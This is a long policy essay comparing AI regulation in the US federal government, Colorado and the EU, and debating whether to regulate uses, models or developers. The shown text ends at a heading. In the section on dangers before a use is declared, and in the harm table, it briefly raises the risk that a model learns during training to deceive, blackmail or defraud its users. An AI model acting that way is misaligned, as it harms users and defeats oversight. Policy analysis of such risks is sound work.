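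In November a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to Uuk, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. EPA long relied on company submissions about GenX, which supports their point.

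## US rules that attach to AI uses in federal agencies and Colorado

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so no federal list of high-risk uses applies to private employers the way the EU's will. But federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year and take precautions with the riskier ones. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required similar precautions from private firms, but replaced it before anyone had enforced it.

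### What federal agencies must do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the current rules for agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued on 3 April 2025. A use of AI is "high-impact" if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, safety, or access to a job or a loan. A use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision.

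The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition can exempt it by writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who may overrule the decision. OMB sees the reasons only if it asks for them, but the agency must publish a summary.

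For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment;
- write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, and have someone in the agency who didn't work on the system review it;
- monitor its performance and look for harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
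- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

An agency that buys a general-purpose model usually can't inspect its code or training data, but it can send the model questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. A private employer could do the same, so it is more realistic to ask employers for such tests than to ask them to document how someone else trained the model.

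Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices. An agency that hasn't done so must stop that use of the AI, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement. The officer must explain in writing why meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work, and report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

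The memorandum also requires an impact assessment to set out how the agency will reassess the AI after a "significant modification", which can mean a change in its intended purpose with no change to the software. An agency that had assessed a tool for ranking job applicants would therefore have to reassess it before using it to choose which employees to dismiss. However, the agency does the reassessment itself and needs no outside approval for the new use.

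### How one chatbot appears in an inventory

An agency may give the same chatbot to thousands of employees, who use it for hundreds of tasks. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to require a separate entry for every use of ordinary commercial software. It lists 20 common uses, such as writing first drafts, summarising reports and generating code, which an agency can report once even if many offices share them. High-impact uses always need their own entries.

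| What staff do with the chatbot | How the agency reports it |
|---|---|
| Employees in 12 offices draft emails. | One line on its list of common uses |
| Employees in the same offices summarise long reports. | A second line on that list |
| The personnel office ranks job applicants and relies mainly on the ranking to choose whom to interview. | A separate, high-impact entry with details of testing and appeals |
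| The personnel office ranks applicants, but an official decides that the ranking isn't a principal basis for the choice. | A separate entry, marked "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact" |

In practice, some agencies published separate lists of the commercial AI products they had, including chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The public can learn from such a list which product an agency bought, but little about what the staff do with it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that other agencies listed the same tool several times for different offices, sometimes with different risk labels.

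An individual entry also gives the date the use began. EPA had no such record for Inhance's process. If a future rule exempted ongoing uses, these dates could settle many disputes about which uses were already under way.

### What the latest inventories contain

The 2025 inventories list 3,611 individual uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that about half were in operation or being piloted. Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses (12.3%) as high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for nearly half of those.

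Government Executive puts the growth in reported federal AI uses since 2024 at 105%, from 1,757, while Brookings puts it at 69%, which implies a starting figure of about 2,130. Even the lower figure overstates the growth in the government's actual use of AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase came from changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research and development, rather than a major change in use.

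Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, grew faster than AI uses overall. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 generative AI uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, while the agencies' total AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. These counts don't measure how many people use the technology. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Most of what those employees do with the chatbots probably falls under the common uses.

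Auditors have repeatedly found gaps in agencies' AI inventories. In an early audit, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of 20 agencies, and two agencies had listed things they later decided weren't AI. In March 2026, GAO reported that the IRS's inventory omitted some of its AI uses, and that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled people to support or develop AI tools. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

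The inventories also leave out some uses by design. The Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses, and the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research are exempt. An agency may withhold an entry from the public if the law protects the information, but not to avoid embarrassment.

### Who decides that a use is high-impact

Each agency classifies its own AI uses, and the result depends heavily on how it interprets "a principal basis". Two parts of the Department of Homeland Security interpret it differently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement exempted uses whose output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact, while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action.

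Across the government, agencies exempted 110 uses that the memorandum presumed to be high-impact. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that eight had gained a higher-risk label and 32 had lost it, including tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't a principal basis for the decision.

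Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be harder to evade, since an official can nearly always point to some other reason for a decision. It would also cover many more uses, including some where the AI hardly matters, and agencies already struggle with the paperwork for the uses covered now. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about precautions. Agencies first filed these inventories months before the April deadline, so some may still have been working on the precautions. But several agencies revised their inventories around the deadline, and some added detail while others removed the high-impact label.

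### A proposal to require consent from Congress

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes moving the decision from agencies to Congress for the AI uses most open to political abuse. Congress would name "Protected Use Cases", perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Agencies could not use advanced AI for these without a law approving the particular deployment. To get that approval, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards, and who could use it for what purposes.

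O'Keefe's argument starts from the fact that soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders, and risk punishment if they obey them. An AI system might obey every order and do the work of a whole department. The Senate already confirms department heads, and the design of such a system could matter as much as who runs the department. Congress can't write rules in advance for every design choice, but it could judge a specific proposal.

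One example is a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to find possible crimes and recommend prosecutions. It might catch many criminals, but a government could use it against its opponents and ignore its allies. Congress could approve the system for one purpose and forbid the executive branch to adapt it for riskier ones. Such a use would then need a new law, a much stricter requirement than the reassessment under M-25-21.

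One objection is that Congress would block useful systems through gridlock or approve dangerous ones it didn't understand. O'Keefe proposes a new congressional office of AI experts, with separate staff for each party, and would exempt testing and narrow AI systems from the requirement. The office would help with the lack of expertise but not much with the gridlock. A two-year delay might be acceptable for AI that recommends prosecutions, where a wrongful case can ruin someone's life, but not for AI that processes benefit claims. The proposal therefore depends on a short list of protected uses, which O'Keefe has only begun to sketch. The check would also be weaker when the president's party controls Congress.

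### Colorado's 2024 law and why it never operated

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether to hire them. A model would have been covered when used to rank job applicants but not when used to draft emails.

Colorado's original AI law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement law removed this duty. Under the original law, developers would also have had to give deployers documentation about the system. Deployers would have needed a risk management programme and impact assessments, and would have had to tell people before using a system to make a consequential decision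 about them. Both would have had to notify the attorney general if they discovered that a system had caused discrimination, but neither would have had to notify the state before starting a use.

The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators moved the date to 30 June. Businesses objected to the cost, and many in the technology industry said companies would avoid Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The governor signed the replacement law on 14 May.

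In December 2026, Colorado firms have no duties in practice under either the 2024 act or the law that replaces it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the 2024 act as "never implemented". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals that act only on 1 January 2027, six months after its duties were due to begin. The delay seems to have had little practical effect, because the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had said he would not enforce the old act. The new duties also begin on 1 January, but the attorney general has been able to write rules under the new law since the governor signed it.

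### What the replacement requires

The new law keeps the term "consequential decision" and applies it to seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" such a decision. The influence has to be more than trivial and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This test is wider than the federal one because the output doesn't have to be a principal basis for the decision.

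Suppose an employer in Denver ranks 200 applicants with a general chatbot in January 2027 and interviews the top ten. The employer must tell applicants about the technology beforehand, which it can do with a prominent notice on its jobs page. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the technology played. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, but the employer must offer reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

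If the recruiter asks only for neutral summaries and reads them all, the law probably doesn't apply. It exempts tools that summarise information for human review if they don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. It would be hard to argue that a summary calling an applicant "a weak fit" is exempt.

The law also exempts general chatbots that answer questions if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy prohibits such use. The developer can therefore avoid the law's requirements by prohibiting such use in its policy, much as it can in the EU. The Denver employer probably can't rely on the exemption, because it intends to use the chatbot for a consequential decision. The employer would have to explain the chatbot's role to rejected applicants without any right to documentation from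 the developer.

Dropping the impact assessments saved employers work but removed the protection most likely to reveal discrimination. A bias against older applicants shows up only when someone compares many decisions, and the new law doesn't require employers to make that comparison. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and employers must keep records for three years, so an investigator could compare the decisions later.

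The main duties also don't apply to much of health care. FDA-regulated medical devices are exempt, and so are health providers covered by federal privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. A general chatbot that tells a patient about a pill normally isn't deciding access to health care, so the law wouldn't cover that use either.

### The cost of finding and checking uses

Colorado employers, like federal agencies, decide for themselves whether a rule covers their use of AI. But a federal agency usually has to publish an entry for the use, which let Brookings compare the two parts of Homeland Security. A Colorado employer that decides its ranking tool has only a trivial influence on its decisions doesn't have to tell anyone. The attorney general will have no list of deployers to check, just as EPA had no complete list of the firms it regulated.

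Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, based on 0.4 of a full-time post. That might pay for someone to answer complaints two days a week, but it won't fund many investigations of employers whose applicants never saw a notice. If a violation can be fixed, the firm normally has 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

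The cost to businesses is less clear. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complains that the state has published no estimate. Without one, it is also hard to know whether the 2024 act would have cost as much as its opponents feared. The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties, but Weiser's department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. The Chamber has an interest in delay, but it is right that an informal promise gives firms little to plan around. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked instead for stronger rules.

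## The arguments for regulating AI by use, by model or by developer

The EU and Colorado both regulate uses of AI such as hiring, and the EU also places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Writers on AI policy disagree over whether regulation should mainly target uses, models or developers, in large part because they have different harms in mind.

### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues contrast general-purpose models with older, task-specific AI. Systems that score job applicants, borrowers and tenants all help somebody make a decision about a person. They raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, so one law can sensibly cover them all. General-purpose models have no such common purpose. The same model can write a children's story, where the worry is unsuitable content, or a legal brief, where it may invent a case. A rule for the model has to ignore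 these differences and rely on technical properties such as training compute, which are poor guides to most of the harms.

They also doubt that anyone can test a general-purpose model well in isolation. A tester can check a task-specific hiring tool against past cases with known outcomes, and a second tester can repeat the check. A high score on a general benchmark is much weaker evidence of how a model will rank applicants at one firm, under that firm's instructions.

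Firms can also design products to avoid a technical definition. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted those altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be as risky or riskier, but the law did not cover them.

Wang and colleagues want regulators to examine the whole "risk chain" that leads to a harm, including the steps that don't involve AI. To carry out a biological attack, for example, someone needs an idea, genetic data and a live pathogen, and must then grow, test and release the pathogen. Governments can screen orders for biological materials and license researchers who handle dangerous ones, regardless of what an attacker has learned from a model. They should also check whether AI has weakened these barriers, for instance by suggesting ordinary materials that could replace controlled ones.

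In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a project deadline. The model that drafts it has no access to the harmful page, so it can't distinguish the request from honest office work. The only way to ensure that a model never helps with phishing would be to stop it from drafting emails. The outside defences they favour include scanners that check incoming mail.

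This argument is convincing for a chatbot that only writes text, but weaker for an AI agent that also builds the web page, sends the emails and collects the passwords, because the agent can see most of the attack. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor also played down the danger of biological weapons, arguing that the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. But how much a model can help with that work has to be tested again with each new generation of models.

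Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare models to vehicles. An experienced driver in a heavy pickup truck at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a teenager in a small Fiat at 90. Similarly, a small model can do serious harm in a hospital. One trained mainly on medical literature from North American hospitals may perform badly on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. They suggest rating models for particular uses, somewhat as the video game industry rates games for different ages.

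Investors have also argued for regulating uses. Perault (2025) wrote *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology companies and could profit if developers had fewer duties. Perault argues that complex rules for building models favour large companies that can afford dozens of lawyers, and that governments should instead enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade, and train prosecutors to handle cases that involve AI. Perault notes that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers.

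The point about small firms is reasonable, but the hammer is a selective example. Governments regulate how companies make cars, medicines and many chemicals because punishing users afterwards would not prevent enough harm.

### Whether rules on use mean watching everyone

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that a government which regulates uses must check what everyone does with everything, which naturally leads to "universal surveillance". In his view, if the government regulates the technology instead, the developer can deal with the rules and everyone else is free. Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, had earlier made the milder argument that rules on use often end up far broader than rules for a specific technology.

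Dean Ball quoted both in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 post, and replied that they had confused uses with conduct. OpenAI had just demonstrated a model that could guess a person's mood through a phone camera. The EU bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, although a manager may lawfully judge an employee's mood by looking. Ball preferred laws that forbid harmful conduct, such as fraud, whatever technology someone uses to commit it. Hammond agreed this would be better than the EU's approach, but said it was still broader than using a compute threshold to select the leading developers for oversight.

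Existing rules on use suggest that regulators are more likely to miss most violations than to impose universal surveillance. In 2008 the EPA inspected only a tiny fraction of the firms it regulated, and Colorado has budgeted very little to enforce its new law. Missing most violations may be tolerable in hiring, since employers keep records, applicants can complain, and investigators can examine past decisions.

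Mowshowitz's objection is much stronger where a single missed case could kill thousands, or where the user is someone running a downloaded model at home. A government that regulated only use might have to monitor private computers to prevent such misuse.

Rules on technology are also criticised as surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would track all AI chips so that each side could check on the other. It reports that several critics called the idea an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". But tracking chips in data centres is much less intrusive than checking what people type.

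### Dangers that exist before anyone declares a use

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to regulating uses for a different reason. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and its users would have little chance of noticing. They argue that it makes little sense to put the duty on users when the danger is that the model will blackmail or defraud them. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that some risks come "irreducibly" from the model. He added that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so a regulator that tried to address the more extreme risks use by use could not keep up.

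A legislature can try to solve this by defining uses broadly, but the law then covers much harmless activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the Texas bill HB 1709 defined a "decision" to include small choices that contribute to a larger one. An employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or to ask a model for help drafting the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that senior managers would then control every use of AI, and that workers would stop finding useful applications on their own.

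Supporters of rules on use mostly accept that some exceptions are needed. Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on a model's technical properties under three conditions: rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They think help with biological weapons could meet these conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and make an exception for content that is harmful in itself, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In reply to them, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argued in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that ruling out either across the board is unhelpful.

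### Approval before release, on the FDA's pattern

In 2023 several people proposed that the most capable models should need a government licence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license work above a certain level of capability. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) set out a fuller scheme based on how the FDA reviews the riskiest medical devices. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, have outsiders audit the finished model, and show that it was safe enough to release. In high-risk areas, a product built on the model would then need a second approval, so the scheme covered uses as well as models.

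The institute acknowledged that the cost could entrench large companies, that the FDA mostly assesses products for narrow purposes, and that regulators might depend too heavily on industry expertise. It wanted AI regulators to be funded at least as well as other safety regulators, such as Britain's civil aviation authority, which had more than 1,000 staff.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) took no position on whether to create a new agency. It concluded that FDA's methods fit particular applications best, as in FDA's own work on AI devices, and might never work for the underlying model, because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. But it saw value in how approval makes companies produce evidence. Drug companies learned much more about how their products worked once they had to show results before selling them. The report argued that AI companies should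 have to demonstrate benefits as well as safety, since a regulator can't weigh risks against unmeasured benefits.

*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) examines the comparison in the most detail. Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation, defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. It works for medicines partly because a drug is the same molecule in every patient, so researchers can pool results from thousands of people. The FDA also knows which company is responsible for a drug and can follow its trials, and both the agency and the company know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, shows up in blood tests, and doctors have good estimates of how often it occurs and how it develops.

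General-purpose models are difficult to regulate by approving each model. If every fine-tuned version needed approval, reviewers would have too many to examine properly, but if none did, a dangerous version could escape review. Regulators also lack an established list of AI harms with known frequencies. Carpenter suggests that experts deliberately imagine failures that have never happened, as military planners do in war games, though a frightening scenario should not by itself justify the strictest rule. A small laboratory could also develop a model without a regulator noticing.

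The comparison works better if a few large companies dominate. A regulator can keep track of a handful of developers, and their training runs need so much computing power and money that outsiders may be able to detect them. Carpenter would consider starting with compulsory registration, to learn what evidence it produces and how often developers evade it. Even FDA has trouble overseeing products once they are on sale. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they were supposed to do.

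### What became of the approval proposals

The idea briefly came close to becoming US government policy in 2026. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would make AI companies pass security checks before releasing new models, and compared the checks to drug approval, according to Enterprise DNA's *White House Eyes Mandatory AI Model Vetting, FDA-Style*.

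The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order also states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) interprets that clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI".

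The framework covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, which agencies will measure with a classified test. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that such models may need closer cooperation between government and developers. The framework does not help an applicant whom a model has ranked unfairly.

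Opponents of licensing also fear political abuse. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that a government with FDA-style power over AI would probably use it to punish companies it disliked. That fear is reasonable, but the risk exists even without formal licensing. If the administration already blocks releases informally, as Americans for Responsible Innovation asserts, companies have less protection than they would under a published test with a right of appeal.

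### Crude thresholds and copied models

A law that regulates models has to specify which ones, and most proposals have done so by training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how quickly this approach can fail. California's SB 1047 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which counted the computing power used to train a model but not the computing power it used to answer questions. Around the time the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by spending more time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold but beat many of the leading models at mathematics and coding.

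Even training compute is hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training text for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and the law has to specify whether the extra computing counts. Two states could set different rules, so the same model could be covered in one state but not the other.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that laws often use rough proxies and that compute is easier to measure than danger. Frazier and Reddie dislike these thresholds but would still let them trigger a closer look at a model's training data and intended uses. A capability test, like the one in the June order, avoids the problem of counting operations. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous results if finding one brings them under stricter rules. The government would therefore need to run the test itself or make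 it compulsory.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, approval of the original does not control the copies, so a reviewer would have to judge how dangerous the model is without its safeguards. This makes approval harder, but the case for reviewing a model before release is also stronger because published weights can't be recalled. The bigger problem is that one country's approval rule can't stop its residents from downloading a model published by a foreign developer.

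Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much a published model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. In 2024 they judged the added risk low for finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. The US government now wants early access to frontier models because of what they can do in cyberattacks, so the judgement about software vulnerabilities needs revisiting.

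Testing before release also can't cover everything that happens later. In Fortune (2026), Ion Stoica asks how a regulator could predict what an AI system will do with a tool that didn't exist when the system was certified. Stoica proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead. That would help with gradual problems but come too late for irreversible harm.

### The case for regulating developers

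Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, between five and ten in the United States by their count. They compare AI to banking, where products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug company's actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

A review of one model would also miss some risks that come from combining models. A developer might have a very capable AI agent that knows nothing about dangerous pathogens and a much weaker model that knows about them. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they could help someone make a weapon. A developer can also run a model privately, for example to trade on financial markets, without releasing it or selling it for a particular use.

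Their approach would largely avoid the question of when a modified model counts as new. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a duty to report each new one would be either burdensome or easy to avoid. Instead, a company could regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to create a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

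They leave open how strict the rules should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. The rules are meant to address deception by advanced models, large cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar dangers from frontier AI. They do not propose such rules for facial recognition or software that processes insurance claims, and the rules would do little about a small vendor's unfair hiring tool.

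A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

They have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers. They say the largest companies would still pose distinctive risks and need special rules, which is probably true. For everyone else, they suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient and admit that they have no very good answer. This is a serious gap because openly published models are not far behind the leading closed ones. A rule for the largest developers may mainly provide time to prepare for what smaller ones will be able to do soon afterwards.

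### Whether useful and harmful abilities can be separated

Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* supports regulating developers for another reason. A model that tutors children well has broad knowledge and explains things clearly, which also makes it useful to a criminal who needs instruction. A regulator can't remove the harmful ability and leave the useful one. Leicht argues that under product regulation, regulators count the harm to crime victims but not the benefit to children who learn more. Each interest group then asks for protection against the harm it knows best, and nobody represents the benefits spread across society.

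Leicht also thinks that reviews of single products miss cumulative effects. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, no review of one phone or one app would have revealed it. Leicht would therefore regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build it and who controls the computing power. Leicht accepts that this would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that narrower rules might have prevented.

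The claim about inseparable abilities is largely right, but it can support conclusions other than Leicht's. Narayanan and Kapoor make almost the same observation about emails and phishing, and conclude that society should put its defences where people use the output. A model's ability to compare documents may be inseparable from its ability to rank job applicants, but a legislature can restrict only the ranking. Inseparability is an argument against trying to make the model itself harmless and for regulating uses wherever someone can tell the harmful use from the harmless one in time.

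Leicht also exaggerates how badly product regulation handles trade-offs. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, and the EU can do the same when it decides whether to authorise a use of a dangerous chemical. But regulators make these decisions one product or use at a time, so they would still miss effects like those of smartphones.

### Disagreements that are really about different harms

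Curl and Rozenshtein advise policymakers to decide which harm they want to address before choosing how to regulate. Doing so would end some of the dispute over whether to regulate uses, models or developers.

| Harm | Who could detect it, and when | Most suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool ranks older applicants too low. | The employer or an investigator, by comparing many decisions | The use |
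| A chatbot gives patients wrong advice about a pill. | Testers before release, for common questions; doctors and patients afterwards | The model and any medical product built on it |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon. | Testers before release; suppliers of materials later | The model, and the suppliers and laboratories |
| A model learns to deceive people during training. | The developer, if it looks | The developer |
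| A spy steals a valuable algorithm. | The developer | The developer |

Whether hiring with AI is unfair depends mostly on the employer's instructions, its applicants and how much its staff rely on the AI's ranking, so it makes sense to regulate the use. With biological weapons, the harm could be enormous and the user will hide the purpose, so it would be reckless for regulators to wait for a declared use.

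Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the model, but they agree that studying models makes sense when people rely on flawed medical advice. A model may give the same wrong answer to thousands of patients, and its developer can correct it for all of them at once. But a product that adjusts someone's insulin also needs testing as a finished device.

The remaining disagreement is about priorities. Leicht argues that there is political support for only a few good AI rules, so passing a law on hiring may make it harder to pass one on catastrophic risks. People who put hiring first can answer that unfair rankings harm applicants now, while estimates of the catastrophic risks remain very uncertain. Which law someone puts first depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how soon they think it could happen, and the arguments about regulatory targets can't settle those questions.

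## What a new-use notice for general-purpose models would need

Under the US chemical rules, EPA lists a use in advance, and a firm that wants to start that use must file a notice and wait for a finding. Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for applying this procedure to general-purpose AI models. The design below is therefore an illustration, and many of its numbers are assumptions.

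Suppose a regulator has reviewed a model for office writing, and a hospital uses it to draft letters and meeting minutes. The emergency department then connects the model to the notes nurses take when patients arrive, and has it sort the patients by urgency. The department sees 60,000 patients a year, or about 164 a day. The model is the same, but a mistake that used to produce a clumsy letter could now leave someone having a heart attack in the waiting room for three hours.

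Existing laws would cover some versions of this. A company that sold the model as a tool for sorting patients would normally need FDA clearance, and the EU AI Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses. But a US hospital that writes its own instructions for a general chatbot may not have to tell any regulator. In the EU, Article 25 of the Act could make a hospital that did the same responsible for checking its own compliance, but the hospital wouldn't have to wait for an official decision.

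### Proposals that come close

The nearest published proposal is Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024). In their hypothetical example, a university hospital trains a model to detect depression from patients' voices. An insurance company then obtains the model and runs it on phone calls from applicants. To prevent this, they would require whoever trains a model to state its purpose in advance, and everyone who reuses the model to keep to that purpose. The developer would also have to assess what else people could do with the model. If any of those uses were high-risk, the developer would have to register the model and could not publish its weights until a supervisory authority had decided whether to allow it.

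Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's scheme reviews possible uses at the time of training, whereas a new-use notice covers an actual use that someone is about to start. Their scheme also fits general-purpose models badly, because it ties a model to the purposes for which people collected its training data, and text from millions of sources has no common purpose. A regulator would have to either forbid most uses of the hospital's model or accept a purpose as vague as "helping people with text".

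*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) proposes that some firms that modify a model should have to register and say what they intend to do with it. This would apply mainly to firms that had knowingly weakened the model's safeguards or had other reasons to think they had made it unacceptably risky. The paper does not cover organisations that use a model without modifying it, so a hospital that only wrote new instructions would probably not have to register.

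*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) draws on REACH and other registers to propose a national list of frontier models. Developers would describe each model's functions and check their entries twice a year, and firms that use frontier models would have to verify that the models were registered. The hospital would check that its model was on the list but would not report that it had started using it to sort patients.

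Others have compared AI with chemicals without designing a procedure for new uses. The blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* of AI offers a thought experiment in which companies register systems for well-defined applications such as facial recognition. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* draws lessons from disputes over how to measure the harm from chemicals and radiation, and lists several weaknesses in the comparison.

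### Recording the uses that already exist

A regulator can't tell whether a hospital's use of a model is new unless it knows what hospitals were doing before. Inhance won its case partly because the law didn't define "new". An AI law could avoid that dispute by giving organisations six months to register any existing use that the regulator proposes to list. After that, any unregistered use would count as new, even if it had begun earlier. A hospital that registered its use could continue it under interim conditions.

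This rule would be harsh on organisations that never heard about the deadline, so the regulator would have to contact them directly. Contacting emergency departments is feasible because they are licensed and easy to find, but reaching every employer that might rank job applicants would be much harder.

China already registers algorithms on a moderate scale. By January 2026, more than 450 organisations had filed over 1,400 algorithms with its internet regulator, according to *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026). Each filing includes the algorithm's field of application and a self-assessment. But a list of algorithms doesn't necessarily identify every organisation that uses them.

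Uses can also begin without anybody in charge deciding to start them. OpenAI followed a 0.1% sample of people who opened ChatGPT accounts between October 2025 and May 2026, and found that the number of distinct tasks they had tried had doubled after six months. A nurse might paste arrival notes into a chatbot on a busy night, and the hospital could then honestly report that it had no such use. A hospital can't track everything its staff do with a chatbot, but it can ask each department about five or ten named uses.

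### Which uses count as significant

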